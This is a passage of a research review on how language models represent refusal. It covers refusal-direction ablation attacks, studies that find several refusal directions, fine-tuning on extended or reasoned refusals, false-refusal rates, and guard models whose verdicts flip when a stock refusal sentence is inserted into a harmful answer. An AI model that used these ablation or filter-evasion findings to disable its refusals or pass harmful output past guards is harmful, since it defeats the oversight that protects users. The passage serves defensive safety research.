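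Labunets proves that this happens in an idealised case where passing back through a layer multiplies every example's gradient by the same invertible matrix B. If κ is the ratio of the most B stretches any direction to the least, multiplying by B can raise or lower the stable rank by a factor of at most κ². If B stretches all directions equally, the stable rank stays the same.

The guarantee weakens quickly over several layers. If κ were 2 at each of eight layers, the stable rank could change by a factor of up to 4⁸, or 65,536, which rules out nothing for a matrix of 80 rows. In a real model, the matrix also differs between prompts. Labunets acknowledged both problems and measured the change directly. In a test with fixed prompts, the stable rank of the gradients was on average 2.27 times as high at layer 7 as at layer 15, the last layer. The ratio stayed between 1.93 and 2.47 as the number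 of openings varied, so variety in the openings did reach the middle layers.

### Whether training updates match the refusal direction

If refusal training produces the refusal direction, a training step on a refusal should move activations along it. Labunets tested this on seven sets of 60 prompts. For each prompt, he took one small training step on the first token of an answer, recorded how the activation changed, and restored the original weights. The answers were the model's own refusals, its responses after ablation, or random English words.

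At layer 7, steps toward a refusal moved activations along the refusal direction on average, and steps toward the other two kinds of answer moved them the opposite way. The main axis of these changes had an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction. Two random directions in this model's 2,048-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the match is well above chance but only partial.

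Labunets also compared the changes with what he calls refusal residuals. A prompt's residual is its activation minus the average activation on harmless prompts, so the average residual over the harmful prompts is the refusal direction r. For refusal targets, the residuals and the training changes had similar stable ranks, roughly 1 to 3 out of a possible 60. Beyond their average direction, however, the residuals and the changes overlapped less at layer 7 than at the last layer. The overlap at layer 7 also depended more on which prompts he used than on whether the target was a refusal.

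These results show what further training would do to a model that already refuses. They are weaker evidence about how the refusal direction first arose, since such a model may reuse a direction it already has. Labunets looked for an earlier origin by comparing released versions of the same model. The base version refused little, and ablation had almost no effect on it, but the version after supervised tuning had a working refusal direction.

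Other models may have a usable refusal direction before safety tuning. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that adding a direction computed from the base Llama 3.1 8B model made the supervised fine-tuned version refuse 85% of inputs. Refusal training might therefore strengthen or redirect something the base model already learned. The training objective also affects the direction. In three models, *Beyond Shallow Alignment* found that three post-training methods each moved the refusal direction away from the base model's, and that the resulting directions differed from one another. The wording of refusals can therefore be at most one influence on the final direction.

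### Tests without retraining

Labunets then varied the number of different refusal openings from 1 to 16 in two experiments on the unchanged model. The first used a fixed set of 80 harmful prompts that the model refused with an answer beginning "I". He paired each prompt with a refusal drawn at random from a pool of short phrases, each starting with a different token. As the pool grew, the stable rank of the gradients rose in all layers from 7 to 15.

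At the last layer, the rise soon levelled off. Labunets attributes this to the model's predictions, which stayed the same whatever the target. A simple case shows how strong this limit is. Suppose that the model is certain to begin with "I", and that the targets divide equally among m other tokens. Every row of P − E then contains the same 1 in the column for "I", and its stable rank is

2m / (m + 1).

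This value is 1 for a single target token, 1.78 for eight and 1.88 for sixteen, and it cannot exceed 2. Varied targets would spread the gradients much less in a model that already has a firm stock refusal, because every example also lowers the probability of the same opening. A developer would probably gain more by varying refusals from the start of safety tuning than by adding varied ones later.

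This experiment isolates the effect of openings on gradients. It can't show whether varied openings protect a model, because Labunets didn't train the model on them or attack it afterwards.

The second experiment did include an attack, and it used the nine sets of WildJailbreak prompts described earlier. When the dataset's refusals had more distinct first tokens, the residuals in the middle and late layers had a higher stable rank. Ablation also removed slightly fewer refusals and produced a smaller rise in harmful answers.

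The sets are hard to compare because each contained different prompts. The model was the same throughout, and its activations at the end of a prompt depend on the prompt, not on the dataset's answer to it. The dataset's openings therefore could not have affected the residuals unless the model had trained on these same prompt-answer pairs. More likely, the requests that drew more varied refusals in the dataset were themselves more varied. The model's own refusals to them were much less varied, as described earlier.

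A bound on stable rank shows why varied prompts alone could produce this result. Let v be the average squared distance of the residuals from their mean, r. The average squared length of a residual is then ‖r‖² + v, and at least ‖r‖² of it lies along r, so

sr ≤ 1 + v/‖r‖².

The stable rank is close to 1 when all the harmful prompts shift the activations in nearly the same way. It can rise without the model gaining another way of refusing, either because the shifts vary more around the shared shift or because the shared shift gets smaller.

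### Fine-tuning on chemistry questions

The best evidence comes from a fine-tuning experiment. Labunets took 40 harmless chemistry questions that the model initially did not refuse and paired them with refusals he had collected by hand. He fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each number of openings, using the same questions each time and dividing the openings among them as evenly as possible. The formula above gives the stable rank of the training targets.

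| Different first tokens | Uses of the most common one | Stable rank of the targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 |
| 8 | 5 | 8 |
| 12 | 4 | 10 |
| 16 | 3 | 13.3 |

The copies learned to refuse at different speeds, so Labunets compared them at the earliest checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the questions. He then computed a refusal direction at layer 8 and removed it. Copies trained with more openings had residuals of higher stable rank, especially in the middle and late layers, and lost fewer refusals when the direction was removed. Every copy was given the same prompts, so differences between prompts cannot explain the result.

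Labunets also followed two of the copies throughout training. The largest drop in the refusal rate under ablation was 0.55 (22 of 40 questions) for the copy with 8 openings and 0.375 (15 of 40) for the copy with 16. These peaks could occur at any training step, so they do not describe the matched checkpoints. A difference of seven questions between two training runs could be due to chance, and the trend across all five copies is stronger evidence.

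In both copies, ablation was most damaging when the refusal rate first reached its maximum, and became less damaging with further training. Labunets chose the matched checkpoints partly because they were close to this vulnerable period, so they may be weak evidence about a fully trained model. The step-by-step comparison also does not include a copy trained on a single opening, which would have been the most useful contrast for judging stock refusals.

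The experiment differs from ordinary safety tuning in other ways. It used one small model and English text, trained on one example at a time, and computed the loss only on the first token. In ordinary tuning, the later words of a refusal also affect the weights, and refusals make up a small part of a much larger dataset. The copies also began as safety-tuned models, so they already had a way of refusing that the new training could build on.

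Labunets tested each direction on the same prompts he used to compute it. This gave the attacker an unusual advantage, because the direction was closely fitted to those prompts, and it doesn't show whether the direction would work on new ones. But he removed only one direction, which made the attack weaker. If varied openings spread refusal over three directions, an attacker might remove all three by repeating the ablation. Labunets didn't study such attacks, and he doubts that varied refusals alone would be a complete defence.

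His comparison of released versions of OLMo also suggests that stable rank explains only part of a model's vulnerability. After supervised tuning, the model had much the same refusal direction and stable rank as the later versions, which had also gone through preference training and reinforcement learning, but ablation removed far fewer of its refusals. The refusal direction was longer in the later versions, so they may have depended on it more. But the versions' training differed in many ways, and Labunets does not attribute the change to any one difference.

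### Work that finds several refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) dispute that refusal has only one direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, they searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging activations. They looked for vectors that, when removed, made a model answer harmful requests but changed little else, and, when added, made it refuse harmless ones.

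They found regions of such vectors, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every weighted sum of a few perpendicular directions, with weights of zero or more. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested. Higher-dimensional cones worked better in larger Qwen models than in smaller ones, perhaps because the larger models' activations have more dimensions. In every model family, some vectors in a cone worked less well as the cone's dimension increased.

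Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other. In Gemma 2 2B, Wollschläger and colleagues removed one refusal direction and found that a perpendicular one became weaker in later layers. They therefore searched for pairs in which removing either direction left the other's presence in the activations almost unchanged. They found several such directions, and each disabled refusal more often than a random vector did. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together worked better than removing one, and removing four or more worked better than removing the usual refusal direction.

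In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse a range of jailbreaks and compared its activations before and after this safety tuning. One dominant direction in the activations predicted whether the model would refuse, and removing it eliminated the refusals the model had learned. Weaker directions responded to features of particular jailbreaks, such as role-play or an imagined setting. Removing one of these stopped the model from refusing prompts produced by the rewriting attack but left its resistance to other jailbreaks intact.

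Pan and colleagues also counted how many directions accounted for a fixed share of the change at each layer. After supervised tuning, this number fell to one at the last layer, but after direct preference optimisation it was still rising there. They conjecture that preference training led to more diverse outputs, which would fit a link between the variety of outputs and the number of directions. However, the two versions differed in their training data as well as their objective.

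The refusal direction also varies partly with the reason for refusing. Joad and colleagues found typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 between the directions for eleven sets of requests. Removing a single direction computed from a mixture of all eleven sets eliminated 70% of refusals in Llama 3 8B, 81% in Gemma 2 9B and 87% in Qwen 7B. Removing the direction for an individual set usually eliminated far fewer, and never more than 14% in Gemma. The different kinds of refusal therefore share a large component, which an attacker can find by averaging over enough of them.

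Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared refusals of dangerous requests with refusals of questions the model cannot answer. They wrote 213 groups of four matched prompts, two that a model should decline and two similar ones that it should answer, so differences in topic or phrasing are less likely to explain the results. In six models, the cosine similarity between the directions for the two kinds of refusal peaked at 0.70 to 0.79. A classifier trained on safety refusals classified 80 to 86% of the knowledge cases correctly, but one trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58 to 63% of the safety cases correctly. Guessing would give about 50%.

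Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then represents the reasons in later layers. If that is right, varied explanations might add variety mainly in the layers after the shared decision to refuse. Labunets found that varied openings raised the stable rank in the middle layers too, but he did not separate the decision to refuse from the choice of words.

### Whether several directions contradict the theory

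These studies contradict the claim that refusal has exactly one direction, but they are compatible with Labunets's narrower claim that refusal is concentrated, because the studies and Labunets count different things.

| Study | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labunets | Stable rank of the shifts that harmful prompts cause | About 1 to 3 |
| Wollschläger and colleagues | Dimensions of a region in which each vector controls refusal | Up to 5 |
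| Pan and colleagues | Directions that changed during safety tuning | One dominant, several weaker |
| Joad and colleagues | Similarity of directions for different kinds of refusal | Mostly 0.4 to 0.6, with a shared component |

A model can have a stable rank near 1 and still have several directions that affect refusal, because stable rank gives little weight to weak directions. A direction along which the activations vary little may still affect the model's output. The later work therefore refines the theory, which explains why one direction might dominate but not how many others exist. None of these studies varied the openings of the training refusals, so they do not test the proposed cause.

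The cones undermine the idea that spreading refusal over more directions must make it safer. Wollschläger and colleagues found many vectors that could each disable refusal when removed, so to a defender they look more like points of failure than backups. In Coalson and Hong's terms, the mechanism is still fail-open, but it had some redundancy, since removing several independent directions worked better than removing one. However, Wollschläger and colleagues optimised all their directions toward the same target answers, so they may have missed mechanisms that produce other kinds of refusal.

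Robustness to attack prompts can also change without refusal spreading out inside the model. Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, trained one copy of Mistral 7B on ordinary conversations and another with R2D2, the adversarial method that teaches a fixed refusal. At the end of training, a fixed set of gradient-based attack prompts succeeded on 58% of requests with the first model and 25% with the second. But effective rank, a measure of how spread out refusal is, stayed between 1.23 and 1.27 for both models throughout training.

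Lan and colleagues computed effective rank from average differences between harmful and harmless prompts at several layers and token positions. Unlike Labunets's measure, this does not capture how widely individual prompts scatter. Still, a model can become harder to attack without any sign that refusal has spread over more directions.

At the end of the R2D2 model's training, Lan and colleagues removed the three strongest directions separating harmful from harmless prompts at one layer. The model then refused 97% of harmless requests that look harmful, up from 23%, and the attack prompts stopped working. Removing these directions therefore doesn't always make a model trained on a fixed refusal refuse less. However, the usual attack removes a direction from the whole network rather than from a single layer.

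Models that write out their reasoning before they answer may have another backup, which does not depend on how their refusals begin. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that both the activations and the written reasoning contribute to refusal in these models. When the researchers pushed the activations toward compliance but kept the original reasoning, the model partly resisted. It resisted less when it wrote new reasoning under the same intervention, because the new reasoning could also turn toward compliance.

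## Whether refusals that give reasons hold up better

The varied openings that Labunets tested preserved some refusals under direction ablation. Abu Shairah and colleagues preserved nearly all refusals by training models on longer ones that give reasons. But their training changed several things at once, and experiments that changed fewer of those things have found smaller or less certain benefits.

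### Extended refusals under direction ablation

Abu Shairah and colleagues collected 4,289 harmful prompts from four datasets and had GPT-4o write an extended refusal to each, consisting of a neutral overview, an explicit refusal and a short rationale. They added 5,711 harmless instructions with ordinary answers and fine-tuned three chat models on all 10,000 examples. They then computed new refusal directions from each tuned model and removed the one that lowered refusals most while leaving at least 70% of answers coherent.

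The table shows the results on 550 harmful questions. MMLU is a test of general knowledge, scored in per cent. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. Arrows show the change from before to after ablation.

| Model | Refusals | Coherent answers | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, original | 100 → 20.7% | 100 → 100% | 47.5 → 46.8 | 14.1 → 18.5 |
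| Llama 2 7B, extended refusals | 100 → 92.7% | 100 → 89.1% | 46.4 → 41.8 | 16.7 → 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, original | 93.1 → 15.1% | 100 → 100% | 65.6 → 64.0 | 21.6 → 22.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, extended refusals | 100 → 90.9% | 100 → 98.7% | 65.0 → 64.5 | 23.7 → 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, original | 93.8 → 13.6% | 100 → 100% | 60.9 → 59.6 | 24.1 → 24.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, extended refusals | 100 → 96.7% | 100 → 96.2% | 59.6 → 54.4 | 26.7 → 49.5 |

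Fine-tuning lowered MMLU scores by at most 1.3 points. Ablation then harmed two of the tuned models more than it harmed their originals. Llama 2 lost 4.6 points on MMLU, while the smaller Qwen model lost 5.2 and its perplexity nearly doubled. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal had become tied to the models' general abilities, so that an attacker could not remove refusal without harming those abilities. The larger Qwen model doesn't fit that explanation, because it lost only half a point on MMLU, less than its original did, and still refused 90.9% of the questions.

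Incoherent answers can't explain the result either. Even if the judge had counted every incoherent Llama 2 answer as a refusal, about 82% of the answers would still have been coherent refusals, four times the original model's rate.

### What the extended refusals changed

The length, content and position of the refusal changed together, and the tuned models also had 10,000 more training examples than the originals, over 4,000 of them refusals. This extra training alone may have strengthened refusal, since even without an attack, both Qwen models went from refusing about 93% of the questions to refusing all of them. Abu Shairah and colleagues did not train a control model on the same prompts with short refusals, which would have shown how much of the protection came from the extra training.

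The experiment also does not show that variety helped. Every extended refusal has the same three parts in the same order, so the refusals still follow a template. The overviews probably have more varied openings than stock refusals, because they depend on the topic, but the researchers did not measure this.

The position of the refusal may matter most. A model that opens with a refusal has to determine that response by the end of the prompt, where the ablation attack measures activations to find a refusal direction. A model trained on extended refusals only has to begin an overview at that point, much as it would for a harmless question, and can refuse several sentences later. The attack may then find a direction that has less to do with refusing. An attacker who measured activations later in the answer might do better.

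The researchers' measurements fit this explanation. They computed the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, and in all three models it was smaller after training on extended refusals. In Llama 2 it fell from 112 to 75. They emphasise that ablation then reduced the distance by a smaller percentage in the tuned models than in the originals (18% against 26% for Llama 2), and argue that this preserved the tuned models' ability to distinguish the two kinds of prompt. But the original Llama 2 still had a distance of 83 after ablation, more than the tuned model had before ablation, and it refused only a fifth of the questions. Separation between the activations is therefore not enough to make a model refuse, although distances in differently trained models may not be strictly comparable.

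The scoring also favours extended refusals, because the researchers counted answers that the judge labelled safe as refusals. If ablation had removed a model's explicit refusal but left a harmless overview of the topic, the answer could still have counted as a refusal. A second judge, the guard model Llama Guard 3, gave similar rates of 89 to 95%, but it also judged safety. The protection could be real even if the model no longer refused in the usual sense, because an attacker would not get the harmful details from a harmless overview.

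Abu Shairah and colleagues did not test attacks on the prompt, and they warn that their models may remain vulnerable to them.

### The same requests with and without reasons

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separately tests the parts of a refusal that Abu Shairah and colleagues changed together. The paper fine-tunes base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. The answers to the harmful requests contain a stock refusal statement, a reason, or the statement followed by the reason.

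They then gave the models prompts from four jailbreak-style benchmarks. The table shows the average share of harmful requests that each model answered. The last two columns give the entropy of the model's first token, computed separately for each of 250 direct harmful requests and then averaged.

| Model | Statement only | Statement and reason | Reason only | Entropy, statement and reason | Entropy, reason only |
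|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 21% | 20% | 0.04 | 1.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 27% | 16% | 15% | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16% | 14% | 13% | 0.01 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15% | 16% | 15% | 0.02 | 0.77 |

Adding a reason after the same stock opening made Mistral much safer and Llama somewhat safer, but made little difference to Gemma and none to Qwen. This is consistent with the symptom view, in which an explanation helps by giving the model something to learn after the opening. Length could also explain the result, because training answers with both the opening and a reason averaged 457 characters, while those with only the opening averaged 89. The researchers also trained models on one-sentence reasons about as long as the opening, but did not run those models on the jailbreak benchmarks.

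Removing the stock opening made little difference: models trained on reasons alone answered about one percentage point fewer harmful requests than models trained on both the opening and the reasons. Yet their openings were far less predictable. If the entropies use natural logarithms, as is usual, Llama went from effectively one possible first token to about three. The results showed neither the clear gain in robustness that the weakness view predicts nor the loss predicted by the earlier argument that a single dominant opening is harder to displace under greedy decoding, which the researchers used.

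That result covers only fixed jailbreak prompts. The researchers ran no optimised attack, so none of the prompts targeted these models or the wording of their refusals. Those who see uniform refusals as a weakness expect predictable opening words to matter most when an attack works by making known refusals less likely.

The researchers tested the models trained on 15 varied refusal statements only on direct requests, but the results bear on the protection view. After this training, Mistral answered 10% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard set, compared with 1% after training on the fixed statement. The corresponding rates were 6% and 1% for Gemma, 4% and 2% for Qwen, and 2% in both cases for Llama. Each statement appeared only about 17 times in the 256 training examples, which may have been too few for a model to learn any of them firmly. This is some of the best evidence that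 one repeated refusal can teach a model to decline more reliably than many different ones, at least when the training set is small.

### False refusals

Giving reasons helped most clearly on harmless requests that look harmful. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of such requests, XSTest and OKTest, and on the harmful requests in AdvBench.

| Training answers | XSTest answered | OKTest answered | AdvBench answered |
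|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then reason | 39% | 41% | 2% |
| Neutral prefix, then reason | 44% | 46% | 2% |
| Statement only | 48% | 44% | 3% |
| One of 15 statements, then reason | 55% | 55% | 2% |
| Statement in the middle of the reason | 58% | 52% | 3% |
| Reason, then statement | 60% | 54% | 2% |
| Reason only, in general terms | 66% | 60% | 3% |
| Reason only | 71% | 60% | 2% |
| Reason only, first sentence | 74% | 65% | 2% |
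| Reason only, naming the requested action | 80% | 72% | 4% |

Varying the refusal statement raised the share of XSTest requests answered from 39% to 55%, about half the gain from removing it and giving reasons alone, which raised the share to 71%. Moving the statement to the end did slightly better than varying it. Much of the harm therefore comes from a fixed phrase at the start of the answer. The phrase doesn't have to express a refusal, since the model still answered only 44% of the requests when the same polite thank-you came before every reason.

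Length is unlikely to explain why refusals that give reasons hold up better. A one-sentence reason worked at least as well as the full reason, although it was about as long as the bare refusal statement. Specificity mattered more. Models did best when the reason named the requested action, and worse when it referred to "this kind of behavior".

The researchers tested how a stock statement causes false refusals by choosing five risky words, such as "shoot" and "steal", and training a separate model for each. In each training set, they added the refusal statement only to answers to requests containing the chosen word, about 51 of the 256. The other answers gave only reasons. They then tested 50 harmless requests for each word. Llama answered 88% of the harmless "shoot" requests after training on reasons alone, but 72% when the statement had accompanied that word. Mistral's rate for "steal"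 fell from 68% to 40%. Llama also answered fewer requests about money when the statement had accompanied any of the other words, but the drop was largest when it had accompanied "money".

The models had therefore learned to connect the phrase with a word instead of with harmful intent. More training on bare statements made this worse. Llama's XSTest rate fell from 48% with 256 safety examples to 32% with 512 and 24% with 1,024, but it stayed above 70% when training on reasons alone increased to 512 examples. The advantage of reasons also held for models with 70 and 72 billion parameters.

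Leaving out the statement may make models slightly less safe. On MaliciousInstruct, another set of direct harmful requests, Llama and Mistral each answered 6% of the requests after training on reasons alone, compared with 2% and 0% after training on both parts. With GPT-5.1 as the judge instead, the gap shrank to 2 points for Llama and disappeared for Mistral.

### Safe answers in place of refusals

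A developer can go further and train a model to give a safe, relevant answer to a harmful request instead of declining it. Zhang and colleagues did this by turning each harmful request into a harmless one and training the model on the answer. They compared this method with ordinary refusals in two ways.

In the simpler comparison, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on harmful requests paired with either its own usual responses, which were mostly refusals, or relevant safe answers. They used an ordinary training loss and no harmless requests. The table shows attack success rates, including the original model's.

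| Attack | No extra training | Trained on refusals | Trained on relevant answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request disguised as a programming task | 89.8% | 87.7% | 63.8% |
| Shift in the model's activations | 66.9% | 15.4% | 7.7% |

Relevant answers worked better against both attacks. But against the attack on activations, more training on plain refusals removed about three quarters of the vulnerability by itself. This training is close to the control that Abu Shairah and colleagues did not include, and its effect suggests that extra refusal training could explain much of their result. The two experiments are not fully comparable, because Zhang and colleagues' attack shifted activations instead of removing a direction, and their models, which had trained only on harmful requests, may have become reluctant to answer anything.

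The other comparison used the full method, which also trains the model's internal activations to move from harmful content toward a safe target. When the target came from refusals instead of relevant answers, the success rate rose from 8% to 63% for the attack on activations and from 2% to 76% for an optimised prompt attack. The programming disguise failed with either target.

These are the largest differences between refusals and other safe responses in any of the experiments. They don't show that giving reasons helps, because a relevant answer need not explain why the model won't do what the user asked. The relevant answers were also paired with harmless rewrites of the requests, while the refusals were paired with the original harmful requests, so the activations used as the safe target differed because of both the requests and the responses.

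Relevant answers did not make the models refuse more harmless requests. With the full method, Llama 3 refused 10.1% of harmless requests that look harmful, down from 11.9%. With circuit breakers, which push activations away from harmful content without giving them a safe target, it refused 53.7%. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a compromise in which the model still refuses but developers steer its activations toward explanations and constructive alternatives.

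OpenAI has adopted a related approach on a much larger scale. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes training based on whether the answer is safe instead of whether the request deserves a refusal. The method was a response to a weakness in o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse. o3 answered a neutrally worded question about pyrotechnics in full technical detail, but gave a one-line stock refusal when the same question was worded more suspiciously.

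During reinforcement learning, one grader scores the answer's safety, s, and another its helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

r = h × s.

Suppose graders score three responses to a dangerous request. Full instructions get h = 1 and s = 0, a bare refusal gets h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a general explanation with safe alternatives gets h = 0.6 and s = 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6. A bare refusal is safe but gets little reward, so the model learns to explain its refusals or offer something useful. Such rewards should also discourage stock refusals, although Yuan and colleagues did not measure how varied the models' wording became.

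OpenAI compared a model trained to refuse with one that differed only in its safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The model with the new training was safer on requests that could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about equally safe on openly malicious ones. Its safe answers to malicious requests scored over a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Human reviewers, who judged answers to about 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of its answers safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They also rated a third fewer of its answers clearly unsafe.

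The new training also made the remaining failures less serious, including on malicious requests, although the model gave unsafe answers about illegal activity slightly more often than the refusal-trained one. An attacker who gets past the training may therefore obtain less useful information. But the prompts came from ordinary users, and the comparison did not include optimised attacks, so it is stronger evidence that the model handles ambiguous requests better than that it resists jailbreaks.

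OpenAI used safe completions in all its GPT-5 models. It attributes the later GPT-6 Astra's greater resistance to jailbreaks to new robustness training, so that gain is not evidence that safe completions or stated reasons make a model harder to attack.

### Reasoning before the answer

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is separate from giving the user reasons. In the pyrotechnics example, o3 worked through OpenAI's policy in its reasoning and then gave a stock refusal with no explanation. The models in *Refuse without Refusal* explained their refusals without reasoning beforehand. A general instruction in the test prompts to think step by step did not make up for training on stock statements.

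OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the method behind much current work on safety reasoning. A developer gives a reasoning model a request and a written safety policy, then records the model's reasoning and answer. The developer filters out bad examples, removes the policy from the prompts, and trains a model on the remaining examples so that it learns to recall and apply the policy by itself. Reinforcement learning usually follows. OpenAI used this method for its o-series models, and safe completions build on it.

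In principle, a model that reasons before it answers has more chances to recognise a harmful request, because it can first work out what the request is for. But studies of open models have found that this reasoning often has less effect than expected.

In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) used seven reasoning models as teachers to train six ordinary chat models in this way. The trained models learned to reason about safety but still gave unsafe answers to some jailbreak prompts. For many of the prompts that had produced an unsafe answer, at least five of eight new answers were safe. The models had therefore learned to answer these prompts safely but did not do so consistently.

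The unsafe answers seemed to come from what the models had learned before the safety training. Pathmanathan and Huang compared each trained model's token probabilities with those of the model it started from, and found that the two differed less on unsafe answers than on safe ones. The pattern was clearer in the models' internal activations, so they used those to pick, from eight answers, the one whose activations were least like the original model's. With activations from a fixed middle layer, this method cut attack success by an average of 28 to 35% on three jailbreak benchmarks, but it also lowered scores by 8% on mathematics and 11% on general knowledge. The gains in safety persisted after reinforcement learning.

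Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, asked whether reasoning changes a model's decision. In four open reasoning models, they trained a simple classifier on the activations at the first token of the reasoning. It predicted with a balanced accuracy of 76 to 88% whether the model would eventually refuse, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier given only the word at that position did little better than guessing. As with ordinary refusals, the activations predicted the outcome before the wording did.

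They then cut the reasoning off after its first fifth and had the model write eight final answers. If q is the share of those answers that refuse, 4q(1 − q) is 1 when half of them refuse and 0 when all or none do. It averaged less than 0.2, roughly the value expected if every partial line of reasoning led to the same outcome 95% of the time. The reasoning looked like deliberation in only 15 to 34% of samples, depending on the model, leaning first toward refusing and then toward answering, or the other way round, and 71 to 92% of these reversals had no significant effect on the outcome.

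Turning reasoning on did not reliably make the models safer either. Depending on the model, 70 to 97% of prompts kept the same majority verdict. Where verdicts changed, three models became more willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests, and the fourth became less willing to answer either. Ri and colleagues also tested nine defences meant to improve safety reasoning, and none lowered both harmful answers and false refusals on any of the four models. On Qwen3 8B, for example, one method cut attack success from 87% to 31% but raised false refusals from 6% to 45%. All four models were moderate in size, so the results may not apply to the strongest commercial ones.

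*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found the same drawback when it tested two of these defences on a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model. With either defence, the model refused every harmful request stated outright, but it refused less reliably when it had to piece the harmful aim together from scattered fragments. False refusals rose from 1.6% to 41.2% with one defence and to 36.4% with the other.

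*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) reports a better balance. Its method trains a model to draft an answer in its reasoning and check the draft before replying. The best version averaged 99.2% on safety and correctly answered 97.3% of harmless requests that look harmful. It was also safer than an open version of deliberative alignment. These results don't contradict those of Ri and colleagues, who did not test this method and chose harder harmful prompts. Checking a complete draft may help because harm can be easier to recognise in an answer than in a disguised request, which is also why OpenAI's safe completions judge the answer.

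Showing users a model's safety reasoning can also help attackers, who can study how the model justifies its decisions and use what they learn to steer it toward complying.

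## Whether stock phrases mislead judges and filters

The wording of refusals can also affect the systems that check a model's answers. A commercial service may run each answer through a guard model before the user sees it, and researchers use guard models and other software to decide whether an attack succeeded. If such a system treats a stock refusal as a sign of safety, a harmful answer that contains one could pass the filter or count as a failed attack.

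### The refusal-cue shortcut

Feng and colleagues tested for this problem in August 2026, using nine guard models from six families. They first checked the labels on answers to harmful prompts in two training datasets. In WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals have the label "unharmful", compared with about 22% of the other answers. In GR-Train, the figures are 99.4% and 12%. A rule that labelled every refusal harmless and everything else harmful would be right 89% of the time on the first dataset and 93% on the second. A guard model can therefore do well in training by looking for refusals, and these datasets contain few or no refusals labelled harmful that would correct it.

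The researchers then took harmful answers and inserted one refusing sentence at the start, in the middle or at the end. They used three refusing sentences, derived from the most common refusals in WildGuardMix, and counted an answer as flipped if at least one of the three changed the guard's verdict from harmful to harmless. As a control, they inserted three sentences that did not refuse anything, such as an irrelevant fact, at the start of the same answers.

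The table gives results for seven of the guards on 282 harmful answers. All figures are shares of those answers.

| Guard model | Detected before insertion | Flipped, refusal at start | Flipped, refusal in middle | Flipped, refusal at end | Flipped, control at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 67.4% | 37.7% | 18.9% | 19.6% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 74.1% | 21.7% | 9.3% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
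| GuardReasoner 8B | 75.5% | 16.0% | 7.8% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 64.2% | 18.1% | 8.5% | 23.8% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 62.4% | 6.4% | 2.8% | 10.6% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 76.6% | 8.9% | 4.3% | 16.7% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 81.2% | 6.0% | 2.1% | 3.6% | 3.9% |

A verdict can flip only if the guard had detected the harm, so these figures understate the effect. When a refusal was added to the start, WildGuard missed over half of the harmful answers it had previously detected. On a second test set, a refusal at the end flipped its verdict on 59.4% of harmful answers. Smaller guards were usually easier to mislead than larger ones from the same family. The low figures for refusals in the middle or at the end are hard to interpret because the controls covered only the start.

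The other two guards learned from data based on Aegis2, where many safe answers are not flat refusals. Adding a refusal at the start flipped 5.6% and 4.9% of their verdicts, close to the 5.3% and 3.6% flipped by the control sentences. This fits the training-data explanation but does not prove it, because Feng and colleagues did not train the same guard on both kinds of data.

The shortcut does not depend on one exact phrase. Each of six differently worded refusals flipped some verdicts on all seven guards in the table. The wording did affect how many. With WildGuard, the share ranged from 7.1% for an apology alone to 37.7% for an apology followed by a complete refusal. Training guards on more varied refusals would probably not be enough if the data still labelled every refusal harmless. Adding correctly labelled answers that refuse and then cause harm would address the cause more directly.

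Five of the guards also classify whether an answer is a refusal. When an inserted sentence flipped the harm verdict, it also changed the refusal label in only 19 to 66% of cases, depending on the guard. So a guard could label an answer as complying with a harmful request and still label it harmless.

To counter the shortcut, Feng and colleagues switched off the attention heads and neurons that contributed most to it, without retraining the guards. Refusals at the start then flipped an average of 3.4% of verdicts across the seven guards, down from 16.4%. The average also fell for the other two positions, although the researchers had chosen the components using only refusals at the start. The guards still recognised 96.9% of genuine refusals on average, down from 98.9%.

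The remedy worked less well on the GuardReasoner models, where it removed only about half of the flips. The researchers also tested it with the same three sentences they had used to find the components, so it might not work as well on other wordings. Part of the gain may come from guards calling more answers harmful. Llama Guard 3 1B detected 77% of harmful answers after the change, up from 64%, but when it called an answer harmful, it was right only 56% of the time, down from about 70%.

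### General-purpose models as judges

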